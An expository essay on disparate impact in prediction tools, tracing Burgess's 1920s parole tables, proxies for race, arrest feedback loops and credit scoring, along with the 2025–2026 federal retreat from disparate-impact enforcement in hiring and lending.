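The Luevano decree ended on 1 August 2025 without a ruling that it was unlawful. In March the Justice Department had asked the court to terminate it, arguing that it classified people by race because it required measuring a test's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants and adjusting the test accordingly. After negotiating, the plaintiffs agreed that the decree had expired under its own terms, and the judge dismissed the case and denied the government's motion as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Luevano v. Ezell*. Harmeet Dhillon, who headed the department's civil rights division, presented the outcome as a return to hiring on merit, according to Axios' *Trump admin rescinds Carter‑era DEI mandates for federal hiring* (2025).

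In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management formally retired the Administrative Careers With America exam. In *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time*, the agency's director, Kupor (2026), complained that without strong tests, agencies had too often hired people for their connections, their degrees or how they rated themselves. He promised skill assessments but named no replacement test.

The government was abandoning disparate impact more generally. In early 2025 the Justice Department dropped cases challenging aptitude tests for police officers and firefighters, including one against the Maryland state police, Police1 reported. An executive order that April directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

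On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted and applied them. Under its alternative reading, an aptitude test would count as job-related unless it was irrational or had "no plausible job-relatedness" (quoted in Mondaq). PACE would almost certainly have met that standard, since reasoning ability plausibly helps an administrator. Under *Griggs*, the government would have had to prove the connection.

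Former EEOC leaders objected that the Supreme Court had long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. Husch Blackwell reports that they also said the opinion relied on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice had joined. This is a serious objection to the opinion's account of existing law, but it does not settle what the Court would decide now. The opinion also draws on a recent ruling that narrowed a similar kind of claim under the Voting Rights Act.

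According to NT Lakis, the Office of Personnel Management removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, though agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed methods. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

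Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provisions it added to Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can be liable even if the guidelines disappear. Rejected applicants can sue, but they can expect much less help from the government, which has more power than they do to obtain an employer's records.

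New federal tests will replace a mixture of interviews, self-ratings and, most commonly, résumés. The tests could help Black and Hispanic applicants if that mixture favoured people with connections, or harm them if the tests produce gaps like PACE's. Pass rates alone will not show which has happened, so agencies would need to record the race of applicants and hires before and after each change. Before the settlement, the government collected the race of PACE applicants on only three test dates.

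## Parole prediction tables and factors that stand in for race and class

A parole prediction table gives prisoners points for facts about their past, such as how steadily they worked and where they lived. Some early tables mentioned race, but a table can put one group at a disadvantage without mentioning race or class, because many of these facts differ on average between Black and white people, or between rich and poor.

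### How Burgess built his table

The sociologist Ernest Burgess and two law professors studied parole in Illinois in 1927 and 1928, soon after the discovery that officials had been selling it. The legal scholar Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, describes how little attention most prisoners had been getting. A supervisor and three assistants decided paroles for more than seven thousand prisoners and spent two or three minutes with each one they saw. Files were often so disorganized that a researcher needed a day or more to sort one, and many showed that a prominent politician was working on the case. The legislature enlarged the board in 1927, and its chairman said that members now usually saw a prisoner three or four times before releasing him. They still relied heavily on statements from judges and prosecutors, which the researchers often found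 to be wrong.

Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men from each of three prisons who had left on parole by the end of 1924. He sorted the men into categories on 21 factors, including offence, criminal record, age, work record, type of neighbourhood and father's nationality, and calculated what share of each category had violated parole. A prisoner got one point for each factor on which his category's violation rate was below his prison's average.

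In *Prediction Methods and Parole*, the sociologist Vold (1931) explains the calculation for Joliet prison, where the average was 28.4 per cent. A hypothetical Joliet prisoner has worked irregularly, and a psychiatrist has called him "socially inadequate". The researchers class him as a "ne'er-do-well", their term for a man who did not live entirely by crime but never obeyed the law for long. He earns ten points on the other eighteen factors.

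| Factor | His category | Violation rate at Joliet | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work record | Irregular work | 24.3% | 1 |
| Personality type | Socially inadequate | 22.6% | 1 |
| Social type | Ne'er-do-well | 63.0% | 0 |
| Eighteen other factors | | | 10 (assumed) |
| Total | | | 12 |

Burgess then grouped the Joliet men by their totals and calculated how many in each group had violated parole.

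| Points | Men who violated parole | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 1 of 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 3 of 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 8 of 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 16 of 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 25 of 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 30 of 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 126 of 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 57 of 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |

The prisoner's predicted risk is therefore 15.1 per cent. If the researchers had classed him as a drunkard, a category with a violation rate of 22.7 per cent, he would have had 13 points and a predicted risk of 8.8 per cent. Vold objected that the labels overlapped, since the same man might drink, take drugs, belong to a gang and have no home, and that another researcher would probably have sorted the men differently. The researchers used a good deal of discretion in choosing the labels, even though they added up the points mechanically.

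The scoring was also crude, because it counted only whether a category's parole violation rate was below average, not by how much it differed. At Joliet, men with a record of casual work got no point because their rate was 30.3 per cent, just above the average. Men who had never worked got the same score, although their rate was 44.4 per cent. Gangsters, at 24.1 per cent, earned the point. The rate for drug addicts was 83.3 per cent at Joliet but only 4.3 per cent at Pontiac, the state reformatory, which suggests that some of these rates were based on very few men.

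### How well the tables predicted

Burgess tested his table on the men whose records he had used to build it, which makes any forecast look better than it is. Even so, the table only modestly improved predictions of who would fail. Predicting success for all 1,000 Joliet men would have produced about 285 errors. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and success for the rest, would have produced about 243, an improvement of 15 per cent. Schuessler (1955) reviewed the first three decades of this research in *Parole Prediction* and reported an average improvement of 16 per cent across twenty-two published tables.

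A ranking is more useful to a parole board than a yes-or-no prediction, and the table was better at ranking. Of the 405 men with 12 points or more, 7 per cent had violated parole, a quarter of the prison's average rate.

The tables were not always accurate for new prisoners. Barkev Sanders built one from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the next six months. In the second group, violation rates no longer rose steadily as scores got worse. In Illinois, Michael Hakeem tested a 1938 table, based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935, on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every score, they violated parole less often than the table predicted. Lloyd Ohlin found the same in a much larger sample and worked out how to correct the table each year using the records of men who had just finished their first year on parole.

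In 1934 Ferris Laune, the first actuary at Joliet, asked several inmates for their hunches about how 150 fellow prisoners they knew would do after release. By 1950 researchers could compare the hunches about 110 of these men with how the men had actually done. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither was much better than assuming the average rate for everyone. The study did not compare the method with the judgement of the parole board it was meant to help.

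### Race and nationality in the early tables

Burgess's table included the nationality of a prisoner's father as a factor. Contrary to the prejudices of the time, the sons of recent immigrants, such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, violated parole least often, and the sons of Irish, British and German fathers most often. Burgess reported that 569 of the 3,000 men were Black but did not report their violation rate.

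Burgess's neighbourhood factor was also partly about race. Stevenson and Cox cite his private notes, in which two of the nine neighbourhood categories were "negro neighborhoods" and "negro rooming house neighborhoods". Clark Tibbitts, who had been Burgess's research assistant, published a table for Pontiac in 1931 that gave prisoners "white marks" and "black marks". The table could count a man's race twice, because he got a black mark for being Black and could get another for coming from or returning to a Black community.

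Illinois began using Burgess's method in about 1933, when the legislature paid for sociologists and actuaries to assess everyone being considered for parole. They gave the board a report on each man's chances, but the board still made the decision. The method stayed the same until at least 1940 at Joliet and Menard, and into the 1950s at Pontiac. Hardly any other state used a parole prediction table until the 1960s. Illinois ended parole release in the late 1970s.

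### What later tools dropped and kept

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck at Harvard were working on a similar table at the same time as Burgess. They followed 510 men from the Massachusetts Reformatory for five years after their parole ended, and kept only the factors most closely related to later crime. They added up failure rates instead of points, so a man from a category in which 70 per cent had failed got 70 for that factor. About 7 per cent of the men with the lowest totals were complete failures, compared with 83 per cent of those with the highest.

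The Gluecks' parole table had seven factors, none of which was race or nationality. Vold noticed that four of the seven were about earlier crimes or breaches of prison rules. He asked whether this gave too much weight to the assumption "once a criminal, always a criminal".

Weighting the factors made little difference in Vold's study of Minnesota prisoners. Schuessler reports that scores with and without weights ranked the prisoners in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Ohlin later found that twelve factors predicted as well as Burgess's twenty-one, and by 1955 the Illinois State Prison was using a twelve-factor table.

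In the 1970s the United States Parole Commission adopted the Salient Factor Score, which had seven items:

- earlier convictions
- earlier imprisonment
- age when first locked up
- whether the current offence involved car theft or cheques
- earlier parole revocations
- drug history
- employment history

The score's designers added up points, as Burgess had, because officials could do this easily. Harcourt uses the score to illustrate his main historical finding, that prediction tools gradually dropped family, neighbourhood and social type and came to depend on criminal history. Ohlin's result helps to explain why, since researchers could discard many of the social factors without losing accuracy. But a shorter list could still include race, which was one of the four factors in California's first score.

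The federal parole guidelines combined the Salient Factor Score with the seriousness of the offence to give a usual range of months in prison. Hofer and colleagues credit them with making time served more uniform before the sentencing guidelines existed.

The tables also made parole examiners treat unemployment more uniformly. An examiner who thought a poor work record was a man's own fault now had to count it the same way as one who blamed the local economy. Congress took the opposite approach in 1984 and discouraged the Sentencing Commission from basing prison terms on employment.

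The First Step Act of 2018 brought scores back into federal release decisions. Its tool, PATTERN, estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from factors including age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. Prisoners with low scores can use credits from those programmes to leave prison early. PATTERN does not use race, but a Justice Department review in 2021 found that its general score overestimated reoffending by Black and Hispanic prisoners relative to white ones.

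### What deleting race achieves

Removing father's nationality from Burgess's table would have changed a prisoner's total by one point at most. His neighbourhood, home county, work record and criminal record would still have counted. A man's work record partly reflects his race where employers refuse to hire Black men, and his arrest record partly reflects where the police patrol. These factors are proxies for race and class, but they may also carry information about the individual.

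Two invented cities illustrate the difference between a factor that predicts rearrest only because it stands in for race and one that predicts rearrest within each race. In the first city, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white men leave prison, and 800 of the Black men and 200 of the white men come from the east side. Police later rearrest 40 per cent of the Black men and 20 per cent of the white men, wherever they come from. In the second city, 600 of 1,000 Black parolees and 300 of 1,000 white parolees have served an earlier prison term. Police rearrest 45 per cent of the men with an earlier term and 15 per cent of the others, whatever their race.

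| Rearrest rate | Comes from the east side | Comes from elsewhere | Has an earlier prison term | Has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 40% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| White men | 20% | 20% | 45% | 15% |
| Everyone | 36% | 24% | 45% | 15% |

Burgess's method would use only the bottom row, where both factors seem to predict rearrest. But coming from the east side predicts it only because most east-siders are Black. A white man from the east side would lose a point although he is no more likely to be rearrested than other white men. A table that included this factor would in effect be scoring men by race, and there would be no good reason to keep the factor.

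The earlier prison term predicts rearrest equally well within each race, but it has a disparate impact, because 60 per cent of the Black men lose the point and only 30 per cent of the white men do. Dropping it would hurt some Black prisoners. The 400 Black men who had never been to prison would get the same forecast as everyone else, 28.5 per cent, although their actual rearrest rate is 15 per cent. Whether to keep the factor depends on why more of the Black men had been to prison, and on whether the score is used to decide who stays locked up or who gets help finding work.

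A table's designers can check for this by calculating each factor's effect separately within each race and basing the points on those results. Coming from the east side would then neither add nor subtract points. The designers would need to know prisoners' race, but the officials who use the table would not. The Justice Department objected to the Luevano decree on the grounds that measuring a test's effect by race amounts to classifying people by race, and the same objection would apply to this check.

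Burgess's published figures allow a rough version of the check for work records. At Joliet, 12.2 per cent of men with regular work violated parole, compared with 44.4 per cent of men who had never worked. If this gap arose only because fewer Black men had steady jobs, Black men would have had one violation rate and everyone else another, whatever their work records. The regular workers' rate would be an average of the two, so the lower one could not exceed 12.2 per cent. It would have to belong to the 799 men who were not Black, since otherwise Joliet's overall rate would have been well above 28.4 per cent. Those men would then account for at most 97 of the 284 violations, leaving 187 for the 201 Black men, a rate of 93 per cent. This is hard to believe, so work record almost certainly predicted violations within at least one of the groups. It may still have counted unfairly against men whom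 employers had turned away.

More seriously, the check can't detect errors in the outcome that the table predicts. If police stop people from the east side more often, whatever their race, then coming from there will predict rearrest among Black men and among white men, and the factor will pass the check even if east-siders commit no more crime than anyone else.

### Predictions that feed on their own arrests

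Harcourt asks whether better prediction helped make American prisons more racially unequal. His argument is mainly about police profiling, where forecasts affect whom officers watch and therefore arrest, and those arrests become the evidence for the next forecast.

Suppose group B commits 60 per cent of some crime and group A commits 40 per cent. Police first divide their attention equally, and 60 per cent of the people they arrest are Bs, so they next give group B 60 per cent of their attention. With more crime to find in group B and more officers looking for it, 69 per cent of the next arrests are of Bs. If police keep matching their attention to the latest arrests, the figure rises to 77 per cent and then to 84. The ratio of B arrests to A arrests grows by half each time, although the groups' shares of the crime never change.

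If the groups instead committed equal amounts of crime, police who began by giving group B 60 per cent of their attention would make 60 per cent of their arrests from that group in every round. The original mistake would never grow, but police who relied on the arrest figures would never correct it.

The argument assumes that police follow past arrests this closely, that twice the attention produces twice the arrests, and that nobody changes their behaviour in response. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If closer policing deters people in group B, their share of the crime will fall and the arrests may level off. But people in group A may notice that police are ignoring them and commit more crime. According to Stevenson and Cox, Harcourt's later book *Against Prediction* argues that prediction tools entrench inequality and may not make the public safer.

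A parole table can affect how closely officers supervise a man. Burgess wanted parole officers to spend less time on men who would succeed anyway and to take "unusual precautions" with riskier ones. Most studies counted a man as a failure if the authorities issued a warrant against him for violating parole. Ohlin's *Selection for Parole* (1951) points out that officers often overlooked minor breaches when they thought a man might settle down. An officer who knows that a man has a poor score may watch him more closely and overlook fewer of his breaches. The man then gets a warrant for something that would have gone unnoticed in a man with a better score, and the next table records his category as riskier. Ohlin's yearly corrections would have kept the table up to date, but they would also have carried this error into each new table.

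How much this happened in Illinois is unclear. Violation rates there fell at every score in the late 1930s, so any such effect was weaker than whatever was lowering them. But that does not show whether the gap in rates between parolees with good and bad scores was growing.

Parole tables can explain little of the long rise in racial inequality that concerns Harcourt. Black people made up 23 per cent of new state prisoners in 1926 and 46 per cent in 1982, but as late as 1961 only Illinois and one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. His argument is more plausible for the years after 1970, when police profiling spread, although drug laws and much else also changed then.

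Abolishing the scores would not remove the problem, because a parole board that reads the files sees the same arrests. Predicting only serious crimes that victims usually report would help more, because records of those crimes depend less on where police look.

### Whether the tools' eugenic origins matter

Harcourt traces the tables to the movement to fit punishment to the individual. In 1909 Roscoe Pound, John Henry Wigmore and other leading law professors called for penal treatment adapted to the causes of each man's crime. They wanted researchers to collect data on heredity, temperament, upbringing and home life to find those causes. In Harcourt's account, parole boards at first relied on personal judgement mainly because they lacked the money and staff for anything more scientific, so the tables continued what the reformers had wanted.

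Stevenson and Cox accept much of this but trace the sorting to eugenic criminology and its aim of keeping supposed born criminals locked up. They acknowledge that the early researchers rarely stated this purpose outright, and infer it from the researchers' language, other writings and associates.

This evidence is strong for the Gluecks, who believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies and wanted tribunals that could imprison them for life. It is also strong for Vold, who later chaired a Minnesota committee that suggested considering sterilisation for some sex offenders. It is weaker for Burgess. He co-wrote a textbook that praised the eugenicist Charles Davenport and later sat on the board of *Eugenics Quarterly*, but he treated heredity as one influence among several.

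Stevenson and Cox also point out that almost everything in Burgess's table was settled by the time a man was sentenced. Only the man's punishment record in prison could show whether he had reformed. Burgess may have chosen these factors because he thought criminality was fixed, or he may simply have used what was in the files. He also wrote that a man with an even chance of violating parole could be released under closer supervision instead of serving his maximum term. That would be an odd recommendation from someone who wanted to imprison born criminals permanently, though men with an even chance of violating parole were not his worst risks.

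The researchers' beliefs also don't match their tables very well. The Gluecks believed most strongly in inborn criminality, but they left race and nationality out of their parole table, though they included mental abnormality. Burgess, who wrote mostly about social conditions, included father's nationality. Laune belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but he wanted to measure how prisoners' attitudes changed so that the board could release each man at the best moment.

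The origins of the tables are therefore little help in judging whether a later tool is fair, which requires examining its factors and results. Stevenson and Cox agree that "tainted origins" do not automatically condemn a tool, and that a judge who predicts crime by intuition may reason in the same way. Even if the designers of the Salient Factor Score had never heard of eugenics, its employment item would still have counted against people whom employers would not hire.

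The history is more useful for asking why a given man was a high risk, which early researchers seldom did. Stevenson and Cox give the example of a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich. The risk of theft is high, but the sensible response is to feed the person. In Illinois, men with the same scores began violating parole less often within a few years. Heredity could not explain this, so either their circumstances or the way officers enforced the rules must have changed. A board that treats a bad score as a verdict on a man's character may keep him in prison when finding him a job would have lowered the risk.

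## Credit scoring and the carrying forward of past inequality

Credit scoring applies Burgess's method to borrowers. A lender compares people who repaid past loans with people who did not, assigns points to the facts that distinguished the two groups, and uses an applicant's total to predict whether they will repay. The forecast rests on firmer evidence than a parole table does, because the record of a missed payment depends less on who was watching than the record of an arrest does. But people's chances of paying on time depend partly on the money, family and neighbourhood they started with. Even an accurate score can therefore lead lenders to refuse applicants or charge them more interest because of past inequality.

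### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about a borrower. Its developers start with old loans whose outcomes they know. Suppose a lender has records of 990 loans, of which 900 were repaid and 90 defaulted, so the odds of repayment are 10 to 1. The developers look up two facts that were in each borrower's file on the day of the application.

| Fact | Category | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds | Points |
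|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past two years | No | 720 | 18 | 40 to 1 | +40 |
| | Yes | 180 | 72 | 2.5 to 1 | −40 |
| Length of credit history | Five years or more | 600 | 30 | 20 to 1 | +20 |
| | Under five years | 300 | 60 | 5 to 1 | −20 |

This card adds 20 points each time the odds double and subtracts 20 each time they halve:

points = 20 × log₂(odds in the category ÷ overall odds)

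Every applicant starts at 600 points. An applicant with a short history and no missed payments gets 600 + 40 − 20 = 620. Her predicted odds of repaying are 10 × 4 × ½, or 20 to 1, which is about a 5 per cent chance of default. An applicant with a long history and a missed payment gets 580, which means odds of 5 to 1 and a 17 per cent chance of default. If the lender's cut-off is 600, the first applicant gets the loan and the second does not. Lenders also use scores to set interest rates.

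Multiplying the odds like this assumes the two facts are unrelated among borrowers who repaid and among those who defaulted. Such facts are usually related, so developers estimate all the weights together. Even so, a scorecard uses more of the evidence than Burgess's one-point method did.

Neither fact in the example is about nationality, but a recent immigrant with a perfect American record can score at most 620, while someone with a longer record can reach 660. A lender with a cut-off of 640 would therefore refuse every recent immigrant.

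### What the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed

Most national lenders were using scores by the 1970s, when Congress banned lenders from discounting wives' earnings. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act now forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other traits. The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the Act, and its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) explains how the regulation treated scoring.

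Regulation B distinguishes two ways of assessing applicants. In a judgmental system, a loan officer weighs the applicant's circumstances. The alternative is a scoring system that is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound", which means roughly that its developers built it from the records of real borrowers and can show that it works. Such a system may not use race, sex or any other prohibited trait except age, and it may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over.

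The regulation also helped scoring because lenders, like employers, needed a good business reason for any rule that had a disparate impact. The Federal Reserve thought that a statistically sound model would probably supply that reason for the factors in it. A loan officer who distrusted an applicant's character had no comparable evidence. A scorecard could still break the law if another model would have served the lender as well with less disparate impact, or if one of its factors predicted default mainly by standing in for race.

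Finding such a factor requires knowing the borrowers' race. Federal law generally barred lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications, and credit records did not include it. The law was meant to keep race out of lending decisions, but it also made the results of those decisions hard to check.

### Whether scores stand in for race

In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. Its researchers took the credit records of 301,536 people in June 2003 and again in December 2004, and the Social Security Administration supplied information on race, sex, age and birthplace. They had two commercial scores for each person and also built their own, choosing 19 of 312 factors to predict whether someone would fall seriously behind on any account in those eighteen months. Like commercial developers, they made separate scorecards for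 people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with a serious default.

A newer study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), has much better data. It links credit records from 2004 to 2020 with census and tax records for over 25 million people. The two sets of averages below use different scales, but the groups come in the same order.

| Group | Average rank from 1 to 100 in 2003 (Federal Reserve) | Average score from 300 to 850 in 2020 (Bakker and colleagues) |
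|---|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 | 746 |
| White | 54.0 | 719 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 | 670 |
| Black | 25.6 | 621 |

The 2003 gap in credit scores between Black and white people shrank by more than half when the Federal Reserve accounted for age, sex, marital status and an estimate of income based on neighbourhood. The gap between Hispanic and white people shrank by about three-quarters. But accounting for family income does not remove the difference between Black and white people. In the newer data, Black people whose parents had higher incomes than 90 per cent of families have about the same average score as white people whose parents had higher incomes than only 25 per cent.

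The Federal Reserve tested whether its credit factors were proxies for race by recalculating their weights using only white borrowers. Scores hardly changed, so the factors passed the test. A version of the same check would have shown that living on the east side of the city was a proxy for race in the parole example.

Critics had also objected to counting loans from finance companies, which often served people whom banks turned away. Adding more factors based on these loans to the model, or removing the one already in it, made almost no difference to any group's average score. The test could reveal little about the cheque-cashing firms that worried Maine's regulator, because credit records did not usually cover such firms.

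Length of credit history partly stood in for age. Removing the average age of a person's accounts from the clean-record scorecard would have raised recent immigrants' scores by 6.7 points out of 100 and those of people under 30 by 5.4. But account age also predicted default among people of similar age, so removing it would have made the forecasts worse. Recent immigrants repaid better than their scores predicted, apparently because their short American credit records resembled those of young people, who repay less reliably.

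### Whether scores predict repayment for every group

Lenders defend credit scoring by arguing that it predicts repayment, whoever the borrower is. The evidence supports this claim, since in every group the Federal Reserve examined, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

On average, the scores if anything overstated how reliably Black borrowers repaid. Bakker and colleagues found that 61 per cent of Black people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of white people and 39 per cent of Asian people in the same group. The Federal Reserve had found the same pattern in its older data.

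VantageScore, the company that produces the score in this comparison, had reported no racial bias. It did not know people's race, so it inferred race from their postcodes. Bakker and colleagues also found no bias when they used postcodes, but they did find bias when they used the race that people had reported to the census. The dispute is not quite settled, because later work by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found no such bias among mortgage applicants, who are more creditworthy than the general population.

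Credit scores probably don't exaggerate the risk of lending to Black people as a group. They are still open to criticism, because a score that is accurate for a group on average can be wrong about many of its members, and a correct forecast of default doesn't explain why the person is likely to default.

### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

A thin file contains few loans or few years of history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined the first of these complaints using the credit records of 50 million people. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, an earlier version of the same score, separated mortgage applicants who later defaulted from those who did not.

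A rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether rejected applicants kept up with their other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, keeping up with other debts closely tracked repaying the mortgage.

Their main measure was the chance that the score would rank a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Random guessing would do this half the time. The measure was 7 to 9 per cent lower for minority and low-income applicants, so if the chance were 80 per cent for other applicants, it would be about 73 or 74 per cent for these groups.

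Blattner and Nelson call this noise, but unlike the noise among judges, it lies in how well the score reflects the person.

Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and tried machine-learning methods with hundreds of factors, but these did little to reduce the difference in accuracy. About half of the difference came from the contents of the credit files, including how little information they held. Blattner and Nelson suspect that the rest arose partly because some defaults go unreported and partly because some groups' defaults are harder to predict.

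An invented example shows how a thin file can harm a good borrower. A lender approves anyone whose chance of default is 10 per cent or less. Of 100 applicants, 60 have a 5 per cent chance and 40 have a 20 per cent chance. If their files are thick enough to tell them apart, 60 people get loans. If the files are so thin that everybody looks the same, the lender sees only the average risk:

(60 × 5% + 40 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 11%

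The lender then refuses all 100. It has not overestimated the group's risk, but 60 reliable people have lost loans that they would have got with thicker files. At a limit of 12 per cent, the lender would instead approve everyone, and the 40 riskier applicants would benefit because it could not tell them from the reliable ones. Thin files therefore do most harm to reliable people in groups whose average risk is just above the lender's limit.

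Blattner and Nelson used a model of a mortgage lender to estimate the size of this effect. In the model, giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals would go to people whose rejection had been a commercial mistake. These figures are less certain than the measured difference in accuracy because they come from a simulation that leaves out how lenders set prices.

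### Access to credit, and what loan officers added

None of this shows that borrowers were better off with loan officers. Ideally researchers would compare each group's access to credit before and after lenders adopted scoring, as Autor and Scarborough did with the retail chain's personality test. The Federal Reserve could not make this comparison because scoring had spread decades earlier and few lenders had published any results.

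Household surveys show that the share of families with some debt rose in nearly every group between 1983 and 2004, which fits the idea that cheaper and faster decisions made credit easier to get. But scoring may explain only part of the increase, because much else changed in those years, including financial deregulation. The differences between groups hardly changed or even widened. Scoring probably helped more people to borrow without doing much to help minority borrowers catch up.

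The score was also only part of the decision. Among people with similar scores, Black borrowers paid higher interest than white borrowers on every type of loan for which the Federal Reserve could work out a rate. Black and Hispanic people also seemed more likely to be refused, though the researchers had to guess at refusals from cases where a lender checked someone's credit but no new account followed. Differences in loan type, lender and location explained some of the gap in interest rates, but not all of it. Wealth, the size of the down payment or prejudice might explain more.

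Bakker and colleagues point to many studies that found racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers had discretion. These findings are a reason to prefer scores, but the gap persists without loan officers. Blattner and Nelson cite research by Bartlett and colleagues in which modern online lending still produced different loan terms for different groups.

Comparing only applicants can also understate the racial gap in credit scores. Bakker and colleagues put the gap between Black and white people at 98 points for the whole population, and report that Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found a gap of 41 points among people who applied for mortgages in 2018 and 2019. People with poor scores often don't apply for a mortgage, so a study of how lenders treat applicants leaves them out.

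### Three ways a score could entrench inequality

Entrenchment means that a procedure carries an old inequality forward by using the effects of that inequality as inputs. Critics of credit scoring often fail to distinguish three ways this could happen, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

**Past exclusion from banking lowers today's credit scores.** If banks refused to serve someone's parents, the family may have less wealth to fall back on and less experience of borrowing safely. There is good evidence that people inherit much of their credit standing. Parents' credit scores account for about a third of the repayment gaps by race, class and home town, even though no scoring model uses them. The credit score gap between Black and white people is already 95 points at age 25 and is 92 points at age 60.

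Income and wealth explain less of the gap in debt repayment between Black and white people than one might expect. Bakker and colleagues calculate that a person one percentile higher in income is 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall behind on a debt. Black and white people in their twenties differ by about 16 percentiles in income, which accounts for 5 to 6 points of a 37-point gap in repayment. Adding wealth and income volatility raises the explained share to about a third at most.

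Where people grew up matters more. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved between places at different ages. Each extra year in a place where people were one percentage point less likely to fall behind lowered a child's chance of falling behind as an adult by 0.02 points. Ten years in a place with a rate 20 points lower would reduce that chance by about 4 points. By this method, childhood surroundings account for at least half of the differences between home towns.

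This shows that disadvantage passes down, but not that lenders originally caused it. The most direct evidence on lenders' role comes from a study by Brown, Cookson and Heimer, which found that people who grew up around financial institutions on Native American reservations were less likely to fall behind on debts as adults. Past exclusion is therefore a plausible cause of some of today's gaps, but how much of the gap between Black and white people it explains is still unknown.

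**People who never get a loan produce no repayment data.** In the example above, the lender refused 100 people because their files were thin, and the refusals keep the files thin. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". Their results support this explanation for why scores are less accurate for some groups, as do the Federal Reserve's results for recent immigrants.

A lack of credit history does not explain the difference in average credit scores between Black and white people. Bakker and colleagues found that 94 per cent of Black people had a credit file by age 30, compared with 91 per cent of the whole population. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average and white 30-year-olds had 11. The main difference was in their repayment records. By 30, 73 per cent of Black people and 36 per cent of white people had recently been at least 90 days late on a debt.

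Borrowers with low credit scores pay more interest. The Federal Reserve found that rates fell as scores rose in every group it studied. Higher interest makes the monthly payment harder to meet, and a missed payment lowers the score again, so a low score can lead to a lower one. However, the evidence that higher rates cause many defaults is weak.

People most often failed to pay phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills. A poor score does not directly make these more expensive, though a costly car loan could leave less money for the phone bill. The gaps in missed payments also opened up faster in early adulthood than the gaps in scores, so low scores can't have started them. If the loop were strong, the gap between Black and white people would probably grow over their lives, but it stays about the same. A weaker loop could still be keeping it from closing.

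The Federal Reserve found that differences in interest rates and other loan terms explained almost none of the repayment gap between groups with the same score. This counts against the idea that Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with equal scores because lenders charge them more. The finding does not test whether a low score itself causes defaults, because it compared people with the same score. An experiment that randomly assigned different interest rates to similar borrowers would be far more informative.

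These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Recording rent payments can help a reliable tenant with little credit history, but not someone whose file accurately records unpaid bills. A lender could ignore those bills, but some of its borrowers would then take on debts they could not repay. Reducing that part of the gap requires changes in childhood conditions and family finances, which credit scoring cannot bring about.

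### Lending rules in late 2026

The federal government has stopped using the "effects test", the standard in Regulation B that allowed legal challenges to a neutral scorecard because of its effects. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers the regulation, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule deleted the test, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not agree with the bureau's reading.

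The test had been in Regulation B since 1977. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, argues that the change contradicts about fifty years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators, including the bureau itself. Husch Blackwell reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments also opposed the change, although the number of objections doesn't affect what the statute means. The rule parallels the government's retreat from disparate impact in hiring.

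A lender that deliberately treats applicants differently because of race still breaks the law. But a lender might innocently adopt a factor that predicts default only because it stands in for race. A rejected applicant could have challenged that factor under the old test without proving a bad motive, but has no claim under the Act on the bureau's reading. The Federal Reserve's results suggest that the main credit scores of 2003 would have survived such a challenge, though they don't cover newer models that use other kinds of data.

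Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, long accepted only an older credit score called Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, at first planned to require two newer scores with every loan, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It now lets the lender choose one. On 4 September 2026 it opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

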